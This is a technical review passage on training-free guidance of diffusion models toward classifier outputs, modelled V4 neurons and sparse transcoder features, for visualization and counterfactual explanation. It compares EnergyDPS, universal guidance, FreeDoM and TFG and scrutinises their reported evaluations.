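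If $\beta s$ is roughly normal across the guesses with standard deviation $\tau$, $K$ weighted guesses carry about as much information as $K/e^{\tau^2}$ equally weighted ones, which also limits what a few guesses can do. This divides $K$ by 2.7 for $\tau = 1$ and by about 8,100 for $\tau = 3$.

A related method, diffusion policy gradient, doesn't need the classifier's gradient, so it can be used for objectives that don't have one. As *Calibrated Test-Time Guidance for Bayesian Inference* describes it, the method draws guesses around $\hat x_0$, scores each against a baseline, and moves $x_t$ so that the prediction shifts towards the better ones. An ordinary classifier does have a gradient, which is far more informative than a handful of random guesses in 150,000 dimensions.

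One can also do the averaging with a formula. *Briding Diffusion Posterior Sampling and Monte Carlo methods* (2025), a survey, describes guidance for linear measurements that treats the possible clean images as Gaussian and their covariance as constant. The same algebra carries over to a unit if we treat $s$ as linear near $\hat x_0$ and ask for a particular activation $m$, with objective $-(s(x)-m)^2/2$ and weight $k$. The guidance becomes

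$$\frac{k\,\big(m - s(\hat x_0)\big)\,\nabla_{x_t}s(\hat x_0)}{1+kV_t}, \qquad V_t = \frac{1-\bar\alpha_t}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}\;\nabla_{\hat x_0}s(\hat x_0)\cdot\nabla_{x_t}s(\hat x_0) .$$

$V_t$ estimates how much the activation varies across the images that are still possible. The backward pass computes both gradients anyway, so the correction adds only one dot product. In the one-dimensional example, $V_t = 1-\bar\alpha$, and the formula removes the factor of 9.1. With a deep classifier, the linear approximation is the main weakness, particularly at high noise, where the possible images are far apart.

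### Reweighting a population of samples

Particle methods correct for the error in each guided step after taking it. They run $K$ samples, called particles, in parallel. The algorithm weights every particle after each step and occasionally resamples, copying particles with high weights and dropping those with low ones. Twisted diffusion sampling and Feynman-Kac steering are both particle methods.

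Let $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)$ be the probability density of a move under the ordinary sampler, and $r(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)$ its density under the sampler that actually made the move. The weight for one step can be

$$\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{r(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}\; \exp\!\Big(\beta s\big(\hat x_0(x_{t-1})\big) - \beta s\big(\hat x_0(x_t)\big)\Big),$$

with an initial weight of $e^{\beta s(\hat x_0(x_T))}$. Multiply the weights along a whole run and the intermediate predictions cancel in pairs. What is left is $e^{\beta s(x_0)}$, evaluated on the finished image, times the ratio that accounts for the guided moves. That is the correct weight for the tilted distribution, however poor the intermediate predictions were. Bad predictions make the method inefficient, since good particles may die early, but as $K$ grows the samples converge to the tilted version of whatever distribution the unguided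 sampler produces.

In twisted diffusion sampling, $r$ is the plug-in guided step, so each particle needs all of that step's forward and backward passes, and the total computation is $K$ times that of plug-in guidance. Feynman-Kac steering can instead use the ordinary sampler for the moves and steer only through the weights. It then needs no gradients, only $K$ forward passes through the denoiser and the classifier per step, but images that excite the target class or feature have to appear in the population by chance. This is realistic for a common class, but if a feature fires on one image in ten thousand, a population of sixteen will usually contain no image worth copying.

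Resampling also reduces variety, since the surviving particles may all descend from one ancestor and share its composition. A researcher who wants to know whether a unit responds to several things should therefore run several independent populations. The sampler also has to be stochastic, because under DDIM copies of a particle would stay identical for the rest of the run and the density ratio in the weight would be undefined. The weights use $s$ directly, so a particle that excites the unit through an adversarial pattern gets copied like any other.

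## Experiments that guide the predicted clean image toward units and classes

Three groups have tried plug-in guidance on full-sized networks. The units they targeted were modelled neurons from a monkey's visual cortex, class outputs of ImageNet classifiers, and internal features of a vision network trained without labels. All three groups used diffusion models trained on ImageNet photographs at 256 by 256 pixels. They differ most in how they checked their results. These checks deserve more attention than the pictures, because a good diffusion model produces attractive images even when the unit has little influence on them.

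### Images for modelled neurons in macaque V4

V4 is a mid-level area of the visual cortex. To study a neuron there, researchers record its responses to thousands of photographs, train a network to predict those responses, and search for an image that maximizes the prediction. They can then show that image to the animal. An image that exploits a quirk of the network is not useful here, because the real neuron doesn't have that quirk.

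Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images*, replaced the search over pixels with guided sampling. A noise-aware model was impractical, since training one would have meant showing noisy images to the monkeys. They evaluated the ordinary model on the predicted clean image and changed the noise prediction to

$$\tilde\epsilon(x_t) = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - \lambda\,\frac{\nabla_{x_t} s(\hat x_0)}{\|\nabla_{x_t} s(\hat x_0)\|},$$

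where $s$ is the predicted response of one neuron and $\lambda$ is a constant. (The paper adds the gradient of an energy $E$ and sets $E$ equal to the response. With that sign the sampler would lower the response, so $E$ has to be its negative.)

Dividing by the gradient's length makes every push equally large. For $\lambda = 10$ the push is about 2% as long as a typical noise prediction, which has a length of about 443 for an image of this size, but the pushes add up over the run. The division also changes what the sampler aims at. Matching the formula to the guided score function gives an effective tilt of

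$$\beta_t = \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\|\nabla_{x_t}s(\hat x_0)\|},$$

which differs between steps, images and neurons. A neuron whose response barely changes with the image gets a huge $\beta_t$. So two neurons visualized with the same $\lambda$ have not had the same trade-off between activation and naturalness.

The neuron models take greyscale images of 100 by 100 pixels, so Pierzchlewicz and colleagues shrank the diffusion model's output and averaged its colour channels before evaluating the response. Any colour in the original output therefore comes from the diffusion model alone.

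The experiments used two kinds of model for the same 1,244 neurons. The Gaussian model takes features from the middle of a ResNet50 that was trained adversarially, on images with small changes designed to fool it, and predicts each neuron's response from the features at one learned location. The Attention model is a four-layer network trained from scratch on the recordings, and the location it uses can shift with the image. The comparison covered 90 neurons drawn at random from those that both models predicted well. One ensemble of five networks guided the image generation, and another ensemble, trained independently and of either the same or the other architecture, scored the images.

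The baseline was 1,000 steps of gradient ascent on the pixels, with blurred gradients. Guided sampling took 100 steps with $\lambda = 10$ for the Gaussian model and 50 steps with $\lambda = 5$ for the Attention model, and was 4.7 times faster on average. Both methods kept the best of three random starts. All images had the same overall pixel norm, so neither method could win just by raising the contrast. The mean predicted responses were:

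| Images made with | Scored on | Gradient ascent | Guided diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian model | Another Gaussian ensemble | 11.43 | 11.76 |
| Gaussian model | Attention ensemble | 5.51 | 6.53 |
| Attention model | Another Attention ensemble | 7.59 | 10.56 |
| Attention model | Gaussian ensemble | 4.42 | 5.50 |

The difference in the first row is not statistically significant (p = 0.08), while the other three are, with p-values below 0.0001.

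The images made with the Gaussian model provide the better evidence. Both methods reach about the same activation on an independent ensemble of that architecture, yet the guided images excite the Attention model 19% more than the gradient ascent images do. We would expect this if gradient ascent had partly optimized patterns that only one architecture responds to. For images made with the Attention model, the guided images already have a 39% advantage before the architecture changes, and it shrinks to 24% afterward, so their better transfer may only reflect better optimization.

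Guidance also helped far more within the Attention architecture (39%) than within the Gaussian one (3%). Adversarial training tends to give a network cleaner gradients, so plain ascent may already work well on the Gaussian model, leaving little for the diffusion model to improve. This explanation is a guess, because the two models also differ in depth and training data.

Transfer between models is weaker evidence than a response from a living neuron. Both models learned from the same recordings of responses to natural images, so they should agree best on natural-looking images, which a diffusion prior produces. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues expected their images to drive real neurons at least as well as images from gradient ascent, but tested them only on models. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Karantzas, Franke and colleagues, 2026), a later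 study with several of the same authors, returned to gradient methods. It used gradient ascent and descent in a predictive model to make exciting and suppressing images for V4 neurons, and compared them with the most and least activating of 1.2 million ImageNet photographs.

The prior also complicates comparisons between models. The guided images for the Attention model looked more complex and natural than those from gradient ascent, and more like the images for the Gaussian model. Two models of the same neurons should yield similar images, but the shared diffusion model would make their images more similar anyway. A difference that remains despite the shared prior is more informative. The images for the Attention model were about 10% narrower than those for the Gaussian model, measured by fitting a round envelope to each, and there is no obvious reason why the diffusion model would cause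 this.

Pierzchlewicz and colleagues also used $\lambda$ to choose between naturalness and activation. They generated images for 150 neurons at $\lambda = 1$, 2, 5 and 10, and the predicted response rose with $\lambda$. At suitable settings, the natural-looking images performed about as well as photographs selected for high activation.

### Counterfactual images and the borrowed gradient

In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) started from a photograph instead of pure noise. A visual counterfactual is a small, realistic change to a photograph that makes a classifier assign it to a chosen class, such as turning a chimpanzee into a gorilla while keeping the same background. If the change includes something that isn't part of the animal, the classifier may be relying on it.

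They noised the photograph to the midpoint of a 200-step schedule and denoised from there, so the layout mostly survived. At each step they moved the sampler's mean $\mu_t$ by

$$\Sigma_t\,\|\mu_t\|\left(0.10\,\frac{g}{\|g\|} - 0.15\,\frac{d}{\|d\|}\right),$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the class log-probability on the predicted clean image and $d$ is the gradient of the distance to the original photograph, summed over absolute pixel differences. With both gradients scaled to unit length, the same two coefficients worked across photographs and classifiers. An earlier method, Blended Diffusion, needed new settings for each image. The diffusion model had no class labels in its training, so any feature of the new class had to come from the guidance.

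This worked for robust classifiers, which are trained adversarially, but failed for a Swin transformer, which was accurate but had no adversarial training. In one example meant to turn a ladybug into a weevil, the Swin transformer gave the result a probability of 0.99 for "weevil", though hardly anything visible had changed. Optimizing the classifier objective had changed the image in an adversarial direction, even though the diffusion model had kept it natural.

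Augustin and colleagues therefore brought in a second, robust classifier. Let $v$ be the studied classifier's gradient and $w$ the robust classifier's gradient for the same class. If the angle between them is at most 30°, the sampler follows $w$. If it is larger, the method projects $w$ onto the cone of directions within 30° of $v$. After scaling to unit length, the result is

$$u = \cos 30^\circ\,\frac{v}{\|v\|} + \sin 30^\circ\,\frac{w_\perp}{\|w_\perp\|},$$

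where $w_\perp$ is the part of $w$ perpendicular to $v$. With this direction, Swin, ConvNeXt and EfficientNet classifiers all yielded counterfactuals with recognizable features of the new class. The second gradient raised the time for six images from three minutes to five.

The justification is that every direction in the cone also raises the studied classifier's log-probability, to first order. This fails for the projection as printed if the two gradients are more than 120° apart, because its scaling factor turns negative and reverses the direction. The first-order rise along $u$ is 87% of the rise along $v$, and all of it comes from the $v$ component. It would therefore be the same for any $w_\perp$, including random noise or the gradient for an unrelated class. So high confidence from the studied classifier is not evidence that it responds to the features a person can see.

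The angle ablation illustrates this worry. Augustin and colleagues tried cones from 1° to 50° with a ConvNeXt classifier. At 15° or less, the images often lacked any features of the target class, and at 30° or more, all the images had such features. Measured by squared length, the robust classifier contributes 7% of the direction at 15° and 25% at 30°. The recognizable features appear as the robust classifier's share grows, while following the studied classifier's gradient alone produces almost nothing visible.

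*Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) measured how often the projection takes effect. Over 100 images and 100 timesteps, 97.73% of the gradient pairs were more than 60° apart, so nearly every step used the fixed mixture $u$. The paper concludes that one cannot attribute the changes solely to the studied classifier. The angles don't prove that the two classifiers disagree about everything, because unrelated directions in so many dimensions would be almost exactly 90° apart.

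A random classifier is a cleaner control. Its gradients towards a class are meaningless, so a faithful method should show nothing meaningful. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) ran this control and found that the cone projection still added meaningful directions from the robust classifier to the image.

Augustin and colleagues had run a different control, in which they swapped the robust classifier and kept the one being studied. Across three robust and three ordinary classifiers, changing the robust model altered the images about as little as changing the random seed. The images therefore do not depend on one particular robust network. But all three robust models had the same kind of robust training and may well have learned similar features, so swapping them could change little even if they determined everything visible in the images.

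Some evidence also suggests that the studied classifier shapes the result. Counterfactuals for "granny smith" made with the robust classifier alone contained lettering, a sign that it had learned to associate text with the apple class. The lettering disappeared when the same robust classifier only assisted a Swin transformer or a ConvNeXt. So the projection can remove a feature that the robust classifier would have added, but this doesn't show that the remaining features come from the studied classifier.

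All the published measurements come from a robust classifier without the cone, so they don't settle the matter. On that classifier, the method had a Fréchet Inception Distance of 17.6, against 25.6 for a search restricted to small pixel changes and 27.9 for Blended Diffusion. Twenty machine-learning researchers judged that 62.0% of its images had meaningful features of the target class, against 48.4% for the restricted search and 38.7% for Blended Diffusion. They judged 34.7% of its images realistic, against 52.2% for Blended Diffusion, whose images often looked realistic without showing features of the target class. The original evidence for ordinary classifiers consists of example images.

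The cone-projected images are therefore useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses. When the method added flowers rather than a bee, confidence in "bee" rose for the robust classifier, ConvNeXt and Swin, to varying degrees. This is direct evidence only for the robust classifier. Testing the effect on ConvNeXt and Swin would require editing flowers into photographs without using the robust classifier, then checking whether confidence in "bee" still rises.

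### EnergyDPS on the internal features of DINOv3

Zhou and colleagues studied a large convolutional version of DINOv3, a vision network trained without labels that has no class outputs to visualize. They used no second classifier. The units they visualized were features of a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder whose encoder also takes input from neighbouring positions. They trained it on a million ImageNet images at layer 20 of the network's second stage, where each image is represented as a 16 by 16 grid of positions with 768 numbers each. The transcoder keeps the 64 largest features at each position, and they trained it until it explained 85% of the variance.

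Sampling used the plug-in step described earlier, with the same settings and cap on guidance, and an unconditional ImageNet diffusion model as the prior. The guidance objective was the transcoder feature's own activation, pooled over the grid.

For 100 randomly chosen features, they compared EnergyDPS with MACO and DiffExplainer. MACO, by Fel and colleagues, fixes the Fourier magnitudes and optimizes the rest of the image. DiffExplainer optimizes the prompt embedding of Stable Diffusion. They tuned each method so that its images activated the feature about as strongly as the four ImageNet photographs that activate it most. They then computed two automatic quality scores, QualiCLIP, which uses an image-text model, and NRQM, which was developed to judge enlarged photographs. Higher is better for both. The last row comes from a separate test with a different diffusion model.

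| Method | Mean activation | QualiCLIP | NRQM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 16.51 | 0.42 | 4.49 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.34 | 0.33 | 6.75 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.20 | 0.58 | 6.78 |
| EnergyDPS, face-only diffusion model | not given | 0.48 | 6.74 |

On NRQM, EnergyDPS scores clearly higher than MACO and about the same as DiffExplainer, though the paper's text reverses these two comparisons. On QualiCLIP, EnergyDPS scores 0.72 against MACO's 0.44 at layer 5, but both score 0.43 at layer 25.

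The MACO baseline may also be weaker than the published method. Zhou and colleagues expand the name as "masked augmentation-consistency optimization" and describe optimizing pixels directly, with stability under simple transformations. They don't mention fixing the Fourier magnitudes, which is the central feature of the original method and is meant to suppress high-frequency patterns. If their code follows their description, their baseline is ordinary regularized ascent.

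The face-only test is more informative about the scores than about the prior. The replacement diffusion model was trained only on 70,000 photographs of faces, while the features the paper illustrates include candles, mesh textures and tennis. A model that can draw only faces should be nearly useless for many of them. Zhou and colleagues report that quality drops noticeably. QualiCLIP does fall, but it stays above MACO's, and NRQM hardly changes. Both scores measure how good a picture looks, so they can't show whether it has the right subject.

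### The blinded ratings

Human judgement is closer to what a visualization is for. For each of the 100 features, raters saw four images by one method in a grid, without the method's name. They described the concept the images shared and rated its clarity from 1 (no visible concept) to 4 (very clear). There were four human raters and two AI raters, and their average scores were:

| Rater | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS |
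|---|---|---|---|
| Human 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 |
| Human 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 |
| Human 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 |
| Human 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 |
| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 |

All six human raters ranked EnergyDPS first, but they agreed on little else. Its lead over the next-best method was 0.13 for the first rater and 1.33 for the third, who gave MACO almost the lowest possible score for nearly everything.

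The paper's main text gives average human scores of 1.92 for MACO, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 2.92 for EnergyDPS. The four raters' scores actually average 2.02, 1.79 and 2.88. The published averages match those of the first three raters almost exactly, so the calculation seems to have omitted the fourth. EnergyDPS ranks first either way, but including the fourth rater moves MACO ahead of DiffExplainer.

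Zhou and colleagues also converted the written descriptions of each feature to vectors with a text encoder, weighted them by the clarity score, and measured their variance. It was 0.25 for EnergyDPS, 0.26 for DiffExplainer and 0.29 for MACO, so raters agreed slightly more about what the EnergyDPS images showed.

Images can clearly share a concept that isn't what the feature detects, or is only part of it. Plug-in guidance can make samples more alike than samples from the tilted distribution would be, as the one-dimensional example showed, and four similar images get a higher clarity score than four that show a feature's full range. In a stricter test, raters would use the images to predict which unseen photographs activate the feature, so attractive but misleading images would lower the method's score.

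The same kind of rating supports the choice of features over neurons. GPT-5.4 rated EnergyDPS images for 100 random neurons and 100 random transcoder features. The neurons averaged 2.24 and the features 2.90, and 28% of the neurons passed a threshold of 2.5, compared with 74% of the features. This fits the usual explanation that a single neuron helps represent several unrelated things. However, the ratings come from one AI model, and the paper doesn't report whether the guidance excited the neurons as strongly, relative to their normal range, as it did the features.

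### How the pictures change with the activation level

One feature shows why any visualization has to be reported with its target activation. At low activations, EnergyDPS produced green surfaces with line markings, like a tennis court, often without a ball. As the activation rose, tennis balls appeared consistently and the surroundings varied more. Someone who looked only at the highest-activation images would call this a tennis-ball feature and miss that a court alone activates it too. Zhou and colleagues present this as a single illustrative case, but such a series takes only a few extra runs and should be routine.

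For another feature, number 81, they measured how far guidance moves the samples from the diffusion model's ordinary output. They drew 2,000 images at each setting and computed the Kernel Inception Distance, which compares the feature statistics of two sets of images. Two unguided sets were 0.32 apart. At mean activations of 6.17, 10.28 and 16.17, the distances from the unguided images were 29.7, 49.5 and 64.7.

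The unguided images had a mean activation of only 0.00123. Since the pooled activation is practically never negative, at most one unguided image in about 6,500 can reach 8, or the mean would be higher. If nearly all samples in the strongest setting exceed 8, their divergence from the prior is at least $\log 6500$, or about 8.8 nats. The low mean also implies that the feature was inactive on practically everything the diffusion model normally generates. Plug-in guidance might have no gradient to follow in that situation, but here there evidently was one.

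Zhou and colleagues ran a further experiment whose results are more troubling than they suggest. They added a second objective to the guidance, which was to match the image to a text prompt describing a great white shark. Across four samples, the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7 while the prompt score rose from 4.2 to 40.8, and the images' content changed markedly. When the second objective was instead the pixel distance to a reference picture, the samples came to resemble the picture while the activation again stayed about the same.

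They take this as a warning against mixing other objectives into the study of a feature. The warning applies directly to cone projection, where the robust classifier supplies such an objective. But the result also means that very different pictures can reach the activation at which the methods were compared. Perhaps a small part of each picture contains the pattern the feature responds to, or perhaps the guidance reached the target partly through changes too faint to notice, as it did with the Swin transformer. Testing whether the activation survives slight blurring or noise would help distinguish these explanations, because faint adversarial patterns tend to be fragile.

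### Whether EnergyDPS samples the tilted distribution

Zhou and colleagues call EnergyDPS a faithful sampler of the tilted distribution, but their theorem doesn't cover the plug-in gradient, as explained earlier. It doesn't cover the cap on guidance either, because the exact correction doesn't switch off above a chosen activation. The claim that EnergyDPS samples faithfully therefore depends on the experiments.

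The growing distance from the prior, which they call consistent with the theory, is only weak evidence for it. Almost any method that forces a rare feature to activate, including gradient ascent on raw pixels, will move its samples further from ordinary images as the activation rises.

Their two-dimensional toy problem could have provided a direct test. For any distribution $q$ with the same mean activation as $q_\beta$, the formulas for the tilted distribution give

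$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - \mathrm{KL}(q_\beta\,\|\,p).$$

The first term on the right is the distance from the prior, which Zhou and colleagues estimated. The second term is easy to compute in two dimensions, and subtracting it from the first would have given the distance between the EnergyDPS samples and their target. Zhou and colleagues use a form of this relation elsewhere to prove that searching over prompts can't, in general, reach the tilted distribution.

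The tilted distribution $q_\beta$ isn't available for a real network, but a sampler can still be partly tested against it. Under $q_\beta$, the derivative of the mean activation with respect to $\beta$ equals the variance of the activation. One can therefore run the sampler at several guidance strengths and compare the slope of the mean activation with the variance across samples. The strength in the code may differ from the true $\beta$ by a constant factor, so the ratio of slope to variance only needs to be the same at every strength. A sampler could pass and still draw the wrong images, but a changing ratio would show that it isn't sampling the tilted distribution. The 2,000 samples at each of three strengths for feature 81 would be enough for a first attempt.

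## Universal guidance for classifiers that never saw noise

EnergyDPS and the V4 experiments adjust the noisy image once at each sampling step. Bansal, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models*, found that one adjustment isn't always enough. They added a direct optimization of the predicted clean image and a loop that repeats each sampling step. They wanted to steer a diffusion model with any differentiable network, such as a face recognizer or an object detector, without retraining anything. Their algorithm minimizes a loss, so visualizing a unit only requires setting the loss to $-s(x)$.

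### The algorithm

At each noise level $t$, the sampler goes through the following operations $k$ times.

1. Forward guidance evaluates the classifier on the predicted clean image and corrects the noise prediction: $\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t) - \lambda_t \nabla_{x_t} s(\hat x_0(x_t))$.
2. Backward guidance starts from $\Delta = 0$ and takes $m$ gradient steps on $\Delta$ to increase $s(\hat x_0 + \Delta)$. It then corrects the noise prediction again: $\tilde\epsilon = \hat\epsilon - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t/(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\;\Delta$.
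3. An ordinary sampling step with $\tilde\epsilon$ produces $x_{t-1}$.
4. Self-recurrence adds fresh noise $\epsilon'$ to return to level $t$: $x_t \leftarrow \sqrt{r_t}\,x_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-r_t}\;\epsilon'$, with $r_t = \bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}$ as before. After the last repetition the sampler keeps $x_{t-1}$ and moves on.

The names "forward" and "backward" allude to the two Euler methods for solving differential equations, not to the passes through a network.

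Forward guidance is plug-in guidance written as a change to the noise prediction. Bansal and colleagues set $\lambda_t = c\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, where $c$ is a constant. Since the noise prediction is $-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ times the score function, $c$ is the $\beta$ of the tilted distribution, apart from the plug-in error.

The formula for backward guidance comes from the noising equation. The noisy image $x_t$ is fixed, so if the clean image behind it is $\hat x_0+\Delta$ instead of $\hat x_0$, the noise must be different too. Requiring

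$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,(\hat x_0+\Delta) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\tilde\epsilon$$

and solving for $\tilde\epsilon$ gives the correction. The gradient for $\Delta$ passes through the classifier alone, so each of the $m$ steps is cheaper than a forward-guidance gradient.

Only part of $\Delta$ reaches the next noisy image. Substituting the corrected noise into the DDPM update shows that $x_{t-1}$ moves by

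$$\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,(1-r_t)}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\Delta .$$

On Ho and colleagues' 1000-step schedule, the factor is about 0.003 at the halfway step, 0.02 with a hundred steps left and exactly 1 at the last step. Backward guidance therefore has little effect while the image is noisy, but at the last step it adds its pixel changes to the finished image in full.

### What each operation repairs

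Bansal and colleagues observed that forward guidance alone sometimes favours realism so much that the image misses its target. They showed this by guiding an unconditional ImageNet diffusion model with Faster R-CNN, an object detector. The target was a set of boxes with class labels, and the loss combined the detector's errors in finding objects, placing boxes and naming classes. With forward guidance alone, the pictures looked realistic but contained objects of the wrong category or size, or in the wrong position. Adding backward guidance produced the intended objects in the intended places while keeping the pictures realistic.

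Increasing $c$ instead of using backward guidance made sampling unstable, because the noisy image moved away from the noised natural images faster than the denoiser could bring it back. Lowering $c$ didn't reliably remove artifacts that made images look unnatural. For complex guidance networks, there was sometimes no value of $c$ that gave both a good match and a realistic image.

Self-recurrence addresses that conflict by giving the denoiser several chances to correct the image before the noise level falls. The fresh noise also covers some of the fine patterns that guidance has introduced. With 100 sampling steps, each return to level $t$ replaces about a tenth of the variance near the middle of the schedule. Bansal and colleagues compare $k = 1$, 4 and 10 using a segmentation map, and the object and background fit together better as $k$ grows.

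They chose the strength and the number of repetitions separately for each guiding network. The CLIP network in the table below measures how well an image matches a text or another image.

| Diffusion model | Guiding network | Strength $c$ | Repetitions $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | CLIP with a text | 10 | 8 |
| Stable Diffusion | CLIP with a style image | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion | Object detector | 100 | 3 |
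| Stable Diffusion | Segmentation network | 400 | 10 |
| Stable Diffusion | Face recognition network | 20,000 | 2 |
| Unconditional ImageNet model | CLIP with a text | 2 or 5 | 5 or 10 |
| Unconditional ImageNet model | Object detector | 100 | 3 |

Much of the 10,000-fold range in $c$ must reflect the units of the losses. CLIP's cosine similarity lies between $-1$ and 1, so at $c=10$ the tilt can favour one image over another by a factor of at most $e^{20}$. The same $c$ would have a different effect with a class logit or a sparse autoencoder feature, so a value chosen for one objective can't just be copied to another.

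Forward guidance was already sufficient on Stable Diffusion, and Bansal and colleagues left backward guidance off. Most of the evidence that backward guidance is needed therefore comes from using the detector to guide the ImageNet model, and it consists of example pictures. Still, the detector was trained in the ordinary way and people could see the objects, a better result than plain plug-in guidance gave with the Swin transformer in the counterfactual experiments.

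The paper also guides generation with an ImageNet class, in an experiment that fills in the missing part of a photograph with a dog of a chosen breed. The class signal comes from Dhariwal and Nichol's noise-aware classifier, applied to the noisy image as in the original classifier guidance. The experiment shows that several guidance signals can work together, but not that universal guidance works with the class outputs of an ordinary classifier.

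### Repeating only the middle of the run

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023) kept forward guidance and the repeated steps in *FreeDoM* but dropped backward guidance. Their most useful observation is that forward guidance alone works less well when the diffusion model was trained on more varied images. It met the target within 100 DDIM steps with a model trained only on faces, but with an ImageNet model the result often had little to do with the target. When they used CLIP to guide the ImageNet model toward an orange, some of the images seemed practically random. They attribute this to the sampler having more freedom to drift away from the guidance when the model covers many kinds of images. Repeating the steps corrected the problem in the orange example.

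Bansal and colleagues introduced repetition to restore realism, and Yu and colleagues used it to reach the target. It can do both because each repetition applies another denoising step and another guidance gradient. Raising $k$ therefore also changes how much guidance the image receives, so two runs with different $k$ are comparable only after retuning them to the same activation.

Yu and colleagues then asked where the repetitions matter and divided the run into three stages. In the early stage, the predicted clean image is too blurred for guidance to be useful. Most of the content appears in the middle stage, and little changes in the last. Their sampler repeats steps only in the middle stage, so the repetition count $r_t$ (not the ratio $r_t$ above) is 1 everywhere else. The boundaries of the middle stage depend on the diffusion model, and the researchers set them by experiment.

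For a 512 by 512 image guided by a style picture, FreeDoM took about 84 seconds and the published code for universal guidance took about 40 minutes on the same type of graphics card, a nearly thirtyfold difference. The selective repetition can't explain all of it. Universal guidance used $k=6$ for style and no backward steps, so removing every repetition would have made it only about six times faster. The rest must come from other settings, probably including the number of sampling steps.

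One reported limitation matters for units that detect fine structure. On broad image collections, guidance towards a detailed edge map can fail even with the repetitions. So if a channel responds to a precise arrangement of edges and the generated picture lacks it, the guidance may simply have been too weak to produce it.

### One search space for all the variants

*TFG* (training-free guidance; Ye, Lin and colleagues, 2024) combines these methods into a single algorithm with five settings. $\rho$ sets the strength of the gradient taken through the denoiser, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the direct change to the predicted clean image. Two more set the number of gradient steps on the predicted clean image and the number of times each sampling step is repeated. The fifth, $\gamma$, controls the random noise added to the predicted clean image before classification, which smooths the objective.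 Setting $\gamma$ to zero gives universal guidance. Setting $\mu$ to zero as well gives FreeDoM, and removing the repetitions from FreeDoM gives DPS.

They compared the methods on class guidance with ordinary classifiers, which Bansal and colleagues hadn't tested. For CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, a ResNet guided the sampler. For ImageNet, a vision transformer guided an unconditional diffusion model towards four classes: nematode, kuvasz (a white dog), hamster and tandem bicycle. A different classifier scored the results, so high confidence from the guiding network alone didn't count as success. Each cell below gives the share of images that the scoring classifier assigned to the target class, then the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID).

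| Method, without repetitions | Gradient through the denoiser | Direct change to $\hat x_0$ | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPS | Yes | No | 50.1% / 172 | 38.8% / 193 |
| Loss-guided diffusion with random guesses | Yes | No | 32.2% / 102 | 11.5% / 210 |
| FreeDoM | Yes | No | 34.8% / 135 | 19.7% / 200 |
| Manifold preserving guidance, without its autoencoder | No | Yes | 38.0% / 88.3 | 6.8% / 239 |
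| Universal guidance | Yes | Yes | 45.9% / 94.2 | 25.5% / 205 |
| TFG | Yes | Yes | 52.0% / 91.7 | 40.9% / 176 |

The row without a gradient through the denoiser matters most for the choice between forward and backward guidance. Changing only the clean prediction gave 38.0% on CIFAR-10 but 6.8% on ImageNet. The ImageNet score is the lowest in the table, though still far above the roughly 0.1% expected from an unguided model. For two of the four ImageNet classes, the search for good settings selected a guidance strength of 0.25, the lowest for any image task. Stronger guidance apparently didn't make those images more recognizable to another network. Adversarial patterns would explain this, but confirming it would require knowing how confident the guiding classifier was, which Ye and colleagues don't report.

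The other rows need more caution. Without repetitions, FreeDoM and DPS are the same algorithm, yet their ImageNet scores are 19.7% and 38.8%. The difference can only come from how the strength varied during sampling and from the search over settings. Universal guidance also ran without the repetitions that Bansal and colleagues considered necessary, and the search gave its forward and backward terms equal strengths for every target. Its score of 25.5% therefore measures only part of the method, with restricted tuning.

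Repetitions helped TFG considerably:

| Repetitions | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Bird species |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.0% / 91.7 | 40.9% / 177 | 1.27% / 256 |
| 2 | 66.8% / 88.7 | 52.3% / 163 | 1.66% / 259 |
| 4 | 77.1% / 73.9 | 59.8% / 165 | 2.24% / 259 |

A noise-aware classifier reached 85% on CIFAR-10, so four repetitions closed most of that gap. In the last column, a classifier of 525 bird species guided the same ImageNet diffusion model, and even the best setting almost always failed. Ye and colleagues advise at most four repetitions and four gradient steps on the clean prediction, and found that FID worsens when either number is too large, such as 10. They argue that each repetition removes some error from earlier steps but adds some from the current guidance.

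They also tried a "fake" ordinary classifier, a noise-aware classifier with its noise-level input fixed at zero. It produced much cleaner images than a classifier trained only on clean images did under the same guidance methods. Any demonstration that uses such a classifier will therefore make guidance look easier than it is for the networks people usually study.

Two results on the settings are useful beyond the benchmark. For both kinds of gradient, guidance worked best when its strength increased as the noise fell. This contradicts the theoretical step size for plug-in guidance, which decreases as the noise falls, but it fits the one-dimensional example, where the plug-in gradient was most exaggerated early on. Smoothing worked as well with one random draw as with four, with accuracies of 65.8% and 64.9% respectively, so its benefit seems to come from the noise itself rather than from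 an accurate average. *Finetuning-Free Diffusion Model with Adaptive Constraint Guidance for Inorganic Crystal Structure Generation* (2026) leaves out the smoothing on the grounds that self-recurrence already averages over random noise.

The best settings varied a lot, even between classes of one classifier. On ImageNet the chosen $\mu$ was 0.5 for the nematode and 4 for the hamster. Someone visualizing thousands of features would have to repeat the search for each one or accept that poor settings would spoil some of the pictures.

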